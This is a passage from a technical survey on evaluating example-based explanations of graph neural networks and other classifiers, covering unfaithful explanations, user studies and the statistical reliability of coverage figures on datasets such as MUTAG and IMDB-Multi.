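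*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, a later paper, tests graph networks that compare each input with built-in examples, either learned prototypes or small graph patterns, to see whether the networks depend on them. Altering the nodes or edges of these examples changed the explanations of individual inputs only a little, which suggests that the networks don't use the examples as intended. Many of the examples were also redundant, because inputs that scored high on one tended to score high on others. But the alteration test compares only which nodes the explanations highlight, and an altered prototype might change the class scores without changing those nodes.

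The unrelated explanations that Azzolin and colleagues found in graph networks can even account for every input. One part of these networks selects a piece of the graph as the explanation, and the other predicts the class from that piece. In the synthetic dataset RBGV, the class depends on whether a graph has more red nodes or more blue ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which don't affect the class.

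The selecting part can count the red and blue nodes, then pass on the green node for one class and the violet node for the other. The predicting part only has to learn which colour stands for which class. Accuracy is perfect, but the explanations never include a red or blue node. Two explanations would cover 100% of the dataset under a measure that counts recurring explanations, like GOAt's.

Networks can learn to do this without anyone intending it. Azzolin and colleagues trained several in the normal way and tested their explanations by restoring other parts of the original graph. If the explanation contained everything the network needed, the prediction should stay the same. They rejected an explanation if any of up to 50 attempts changed the prediction. The table gives some of the results for RBGV, for handwritten digits and for sentences labelled by sentiment:

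| Data | Network | Accuracy | Explanations rejected | What the explanations highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | Green and violet nodes |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | The digit |
| Sentences | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | Punctuation and common words |
| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | Emotional words |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0% | 0% | The whole sentence |

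SMGNN gave irrelevant explanations for digits and sensible ones for sentences, so the type of network doesn't determine whether the explanations are relevant. GSAT's 0% on sentences is also guaranteed by construction, because nothing is left to restore when the explanation is the whole sentence.

These failures may be less common with other settings, because Azzolin and colleagues tuned the networks to give short explanations. Their test can also reject a good explanation if the partly restored graph is unlike anything in the training data. They accept this risk because they think passing a misleading explanation is worse. Two older measures of faithfulness rejected fewer of SMGNN's explanations on RBGV, and their results varied widely between training runs.

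### Whether people see the resemblance

High coverage does not show whether a person can see the resemblance between an input and its nearest example. For this reason, Monke and colleagues recommend user studies alongside automatic measures of purity.

User studies are expensive, so some researchers use substitutes. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) uses two formulas, LPIPS and DISTS, to estimate how similar two images look to people. By these measures, its prototypes resembled the inputs about 17% more closely than the best earlier method's prototypes did.

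The paper also tests whether prototypes match inputs in more detail than the class label requires. The network learns only broad labels such as "tree", while the researchers hide narrower ones such as "pine" and "oak" and check whether the prototype chosen for a pine is also a pine. The same check would be useful for coverage, because a set containing only pines might cover the whole class of trees at a wide radius, and the check would show that the set lacked an oak. However, it requires a dataset with two levels of labels.

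Several studies have asked people whether a prototype shows one concept or several. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), 54 participants judged this from the image patches that represent a prototype, and sorted the patches by concept if they saw more than one. *DisParQ* (2026) describes a study in which 120 participants answer the same question and also choose which of four marked regions in a new image the model matches to the prototype. The question about regions has a correct answer, so it tests whether people can predict the model's matches.

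In *ProDG* (2026), participants rated how closely generated prototypes resembled images, then used prototypes to classify images. They were less accurate with bird species than with the broader categories of the large photo dataset ImageNet, which the paper attributes to how similar the species look. A prototype can therefore lie close to the right birds in embedding space without helping a person tell them from another species.

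In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two groups of 25 people judged a program that drives a simulated racing car. Prototypes helped them anticipate when the program would fail, but didn't make them report more confidence overall. Participants sometimes slightly preferred hand-picked prototypes.

Predicting when a network will fail is better evidence of understanding it than finding its explanations convincing. Azzolin and colleagues trained networks to give explanations very close to what people would expect, even though the networks also relied on features that the explanations left out. A study participant asked only how reasonable these explanations seemed would probably have approved of them.

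None of these studies links coverage itself to human understanding. Testing the link would require explanation sets with the same size and similar class scores but different coverage, say 40% and 80%. Participants would study one set and then predict the classifier's labels for new inputs, some inside the radius and some outside. If coverage reflects what people learn from the examples, they should do better on inputs inside the radius. If they do equally well on both, the radius doesn't capture a similarity that people can use.

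## How certain is a coverage figure, and when can two figures be compared?

A coverage figure is usually a proportion estimated from a sample. If 60 of 100 inputs lie within the radius, coverage is 60%, but another 100 inputs from the same source might give 52% or 67%. The figure's reliability depends on the number of inputs and on whether they were also used to choose the examples.

### The Hoeffding interval

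Saha and Bandyopadhyay calculate the margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent values between 0 and 1 can stray from the true mean. Give each input the value 1 if it is covered and 0 if it is not, so that coverage is the average of these values. With n inputs, the probability of an error of at least t is limited by:

Pr( |sample coverage − true coverage| ≥ t ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²)

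Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the accepted chance of error, and solving for t gives the margin:

t = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the margin is about 1.36/√n. The margin is ±0.117 for 134 inputs and ±0.185 for 54. In the ten-input example it is ±0.43, so the measured coverage of 60% is compatible with a true coverage anywhere from 17% to 100%. Halving the margin takes four times as many inputs. A margin of ±0.05 requires 738 inputs, and ±0.01 requires 18,445.

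The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality extends the same margin to the whole coverage curve at once. One can therefore choose the radius after looking at the curve without widening the interval, provided the explanation set was fixed beforehand.

The interval also depends on the inputs being independent draws from the population of interest. MUTAG's compounds come from a 1991 study of nitro compounds, so they are not a random sample of chemicals in general. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, so a chemist who applies the classifier to other kinds of compounds may find a coverage well outside it.

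### The margins on MUTAG and IMDB-Multi

The published margins for MUTAG's two classes are ±0.117 and ±0.185, which correspond to 134 and 54 compounds. For two of the explainers, they give these intervals:

| Class | Explainer | Coverage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenic | XGNN | 0.773 | 0.656 to 0.890 |
| Mutagenic | GNNInterpreter | 0.411 | 0.294 to 0.528 |
| Non-mutagenic | XGNN | 0.885 | 0.700 to 1 |
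| Non-mutagenic | GNNInterpreter | 0.599 | 0.414 to 0.784 |

On the mutagenic class the intervals are far apart, so XGNN's set has the higher coverage. This conclusion holds after correcting for the number of comparisons. Saha and Bandyopadhyay publish 25 coverage intervals, each at 95% confidence, so one or more could easily miss the true coverage. Being 95% confident that all 25 contain the true coverage requires widening the margin from ±0.117 to ±0.161, and the two intervals still don't overlap.

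On the non-mutagenic class the intervals overlap between 0.700 and 0.784, but the two coverages could still differ. They would be equal only if XGNN's figure were far too high and GNNInterpreter's far too low, which is less likely than either error alone.

Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative, because it allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs at a coverage of 50%. Proportions near 0 or 1 vary less from sample to sample. The Wilson interval accounts for this, but it relies on an approximation. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses it for another proportion, the share of partial edits that leave a prediction unchanged. For coverage of the 54 non-mutagenic compounds, the Wilson interval is about 0.77 to 0.95 for XGNN and 0.47 to 0.72 for GNNInterpreter, so the two intervals don't overlap.

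The published margin of ±0.018 for class 0 of IMDB-Multi can't be right, because it would require more than 5,000 graphs and the whole dataset has 1,500. Even if every graph belonged to this class, the margin would be ±0.035. The margins for the other two classes imply roughly 310 and 490 graphs. If the remaining 700 belong to class 0, its margin should be about ±0.051. The intervals for GNNInterpreter (0.911) and PAGE (0.947) only just touch with the published margin, but share about two thirds of their width with the estimated one.

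### Comparing two sets input by input

When two explanation sets are measured on the same inputs, comparing their separate intervals ignores which inputs each set covers. A paired comparison uses only the inputs that exactly one set covers, because inputs that both or neither cover don't favour either set. If the two sets had the same true coverage, each input covered by exactly one set would be equally likely to favour either.

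Suppose that set A covers 80 of 100 inputs and set B covers 70. The Hoeffding intervals overlap widely, at 66% to 94% and 56% to 84%. What the data show depends on which inputs the sets share:

| Covered by A alone | Covered by B alone | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 10 | 10% |

In the first row, A covers every input that B covers and ten more, which would rarely happen by chance. In the second row, the same difference of ten could well be due to chance. Each set has the same coverage figure in both rows, so readers can tell the two cases apart only if researchers publish which inputs each set covers.

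For the non-mutagenic compounds, the published totals are enough to judge whether the difference in coverage could be chance. XGNN's coverage corresponds to about 48 of the 54 compounds and GNNInterpreter's to about 32. XGNN therefore missed about six, so GNNInterpreter alone covered at most six. If it covered all six, which is the case least favourable to finding a difference, XGNN alone covered 22. If each method were equally likely to be the only one covering a compound, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 6 would have a probability of about 0.4%. The difference is therefore unlikely to be chance, even though the Hoeffding intervals overlap.

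The counts are approximate because none of the six MUTAG coverages corresponds to a whole number of compounds out of 134 or 54. The coverages may be averages over several runs of each explainer. Explainers often involve random choices, so a second run can produce different motifs. The intervals above describe particular explanation sets. Showing that one *explainer* is better also requires measuring how much coverage varies between runs, which a larger sample of inputs doesn't reduce.

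### Choosing and measuring on the same inputs

The Hoeffding interval can fail if someone chose the examples because they covered the same inputs used to measure coverage. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate explanation sets, each with a true coverage of 50%, and their results on a sample of 100 inputs vary independently. The best of them will typically cover about 66 of the 100. The interval around that figure runs from 52% to 80%, which excludes the true value. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any one set chosen in advance, but a set chosen for having the highest coverage in the sample is likely to have exceeded its true coverage by chance.

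One remedy is to widen the margin until it holds for every set that could have been chosen. With N possible sets, ln(2/δ) becomes ln(2N/δ). For example, there are 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten prototypes from 1,000 candidates. If coverage is measured on 1,000 inputs and the candidates come from different data, the margin grows from ±0.043 to ±0.17. Getting back to ±0.043 would take almost 16 times as many inputs.

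Work on elections suggests that selecting examples unavoidably increases the amount of data needed. *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (Kehne, 2026) studies how many randomly sampled voters are needed to choose a committee of k candidates. One aim is to maximise the share of all voters who approve of at least one member, which is maximum coverage with voters as inputs and committee members as examples. To come within roughly 1/k² of the best possible share, the number of sampled voters has to grow as k⁵ times the logarithm of the number of candidates. The upper and lower bounds match, so no selection rule can avoid this growth in the worst case.

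A milder version of the problem affects the published margins for greedy gain area. Saha and Bandyopadhyay's proof allows for ten sets of motifs, one for each step of the greedy order, as if that order were fixed in advance. But the sample determines the order, so any combination of the ten motifs could have come first. Allowing for all 1,023 combinations widens the margin for the mutagenic class from ±0.150 to ±0.199.

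The simpler remedy is to choose the examples on one part of the data and measure coverage on the other, where the ordinary Hoeffding interval is valid. This makes the sample smaller. Holding out half of the 54 non-mutagenic compounds would leave 27 for measuring coverage, with a margin of ±0.26. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results uses all the data, but the average describes two different explanation sets.

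The MUTAG figures apparently don't come from held-out inputs, since 134 and 54 add up to all 188 compounds in the dataset. PAGE takes its motifs from the data, whereas XGNN builds them from the classifier's scores without using the compounds. If PAGE took its motifs from the same compounds on which coverage was measured, it had an advantage over XGNN on the mutagenic class, where PAGE's coverage was 0.778 and XGNN's was 0.773.

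Ideally, the held-out inputs should also be new to the classifier, because a network may embed its training inputs closer together than unfamiliar ones. The choice of split matters too. OGB-MOLHIV's standard split puts molecules with different chemical frameworks into the training and test sets, so coverage on its test set would show whether the motifs extend to unfamiliar structures. This is a harder test than a random split.

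Held-out inputs also lose their value if they guide later choices. A researcher who checks coverage on them, revises the motifs and checks again is using those inputs to select motifs. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) addresses this with Thresholdout, which lets the analyst examine the training data freely but gives only averages with added noise from the held-out data. For an explanation set, it is usually easier to keep a final batch of inputs and use it once.

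In active learning, the selection rule has access to the position of every input, even when the labels are hidden. Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, applies Hoeffding's inequality only to labels hidden from the selection rule. This works for a classifier's errors, which depend on the labels, but not for coverage, which depends on where the inputs lie.

### Guarantees for every set of balls

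Counting possible sets works only if there are finitely many. A generated motif can land anywhere in embedding space, so the number of possible sets has no limit. Do and colleagues prove a guarantee for this case. It limits the largest error, over every possible placement of k balls, in the share of the population that the balls cover together:

Pr( largest error ≥ ε ) ≤ (C/ε) · √( 2·V·k·log(3k) / n )

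V is the VC dimension of a single ball, which is d + 1 in a d-dimensional Euclidean space, and C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The right-hand side shrinks as 1/√n, so sample coverage becomes reliable for all sets at once as the number of inputs n grows, no matter how someone chose the examples. But with ten balls and embeddings of 64 numbers, even if C were 1, it would take hundreds of thousands of inputs for the bound on the expected largest error to fall below 0.1.

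Real embeddings may occupy only a small part of their space, for example a curved surface with few dimensions. Do and colleagues show that the dimension of the surface can then replace that of the whole space, provided the balls are centred on the surface and the data are not concentrated near the edge of any ball. The second condition means that a small change in radius can't change a ball's coverage by much.

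They also treat balls centred on the sampled inputs themselves, as when real inputs serve as prototypes. With exact distances, the first of their two limits for this case is:

Pr( largest error ≥ ε ) ≤ (1/ε) · √( 2k·ln(2en) / n )

For ten prototypes and 134 inputs, the theorem's bound on the probability of any error below 0.99 is above 1, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a dataset like MUTAG. Lowering the bound to 5% for an error of 0.1 would take more than 14 million inputs.

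That number is so large mostly because the proof bounds the average error and then converts it to a probability with Markov's inequality, which is very loose. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each possible choice of ten inputs and adding up the probabilities gives the same assurance with about 3,500 inputs. This works because, once the ten prototypes are fixed, the remaining inputs are still independent draws. Do and colleagues leave to a later article a fuller analysis of using the same points both as centres and for measurement.

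Bae and colleagues note that active learning typically starts with tens of thousands of unlabelled inputs, so estimated coverage will be very close to the true value. Their inequality applies only to a set of prototypes fixed in advance. With 50,000 inputs, however, the margin is still only about ±0.03 even after allowing for every choice of ten prototypes.

### Figures from two classifiers

A narrow interval doesn't make coverage figures from two classifiers comparable, even if both use the same formula. Each classifier has its own embedding, radius and set of inputs that it assigns to the class.

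Coverage can also differ because two classifiers assign different inputs to the class. Suppose that classifiers A and B each label 100 compounds mutagenic, and that 80 of these are the same. Each classifier's explanation set covers 70 of the shared compounds. A's set covers 5 of the 20 compounds that only A labels mutagenic, and B's set covers 19 of B's 20. Coverage is therefore 75% for A and 89% for B, although it is equal on the shared compounds. Reporting coverage on the shared compounds alongside the full figure would show that the gap comes from the compounds on which the classifiers disagree.

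Differences in embedding and radius are harder to remove. Equilbey points out that changing the distance alters both the covering radius and the Lipschitz constants, so distances have to be compared through quantities that don't depend on scale. One reference the paper uses is the smallest distance between two inputs with different labels. If that distance is 2 in one model and 4 in another, radii of 0.5 and 3 are a quarter and three quarters of it, so the second radius is much more lenient. The median distance between inputs of different classes would be a more stable reference, since a single odd pair can determine the smallest distance.

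Scaling the radius still doesn't make two embeddings alike, because one classifier may pack a class tightly while the other spreads it out. It helps to compare each coverage figure with the real-input baseline for the same model. If motifs cover 60% of a class in one model, where ten random real inputs cover 65%, and 70% in another, where real inputs cover 95%, the motifs in the first model do better relative to their baseline. This comparison shows how well each set does within its own model, which is usually what people want to know.

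### What to report with a coverage figure

The denominator needs particular care when a paper reports other averages beside coverage, because they may not share it. Sarvmaili calculates coverage over every attempted explanation but average edit size over only the successful ones, and interprets edit size only alongside coverage. The successful counterfactuals removed between 2.6 and 4.7 edges on average, depending on the dataset, but on the dataset with the lowest coverage the average describes fewer than 5% of the attempts.

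The table lists what a reader needs in order to interpret or reproduce a coverage figure, using XGNN's 0.773 on MUTAG as an example:

| Item | XGNN, mutagenic class |
|---|---|
| Definition | Share of inputs within a radius of at least one motif |
| Denominator | The compounds that the classifier labels mutagenic, apparently 134 |
| Distance | Angle between embeddings |
| Radius rule | 2 arcsin(1/(4L)), with L from the final layer; the resulting angle should be stated too |
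| Number of examples | 10 motifs |
| Held-out inputs | Apparently none |
| Interval | ±0.117 at 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality |
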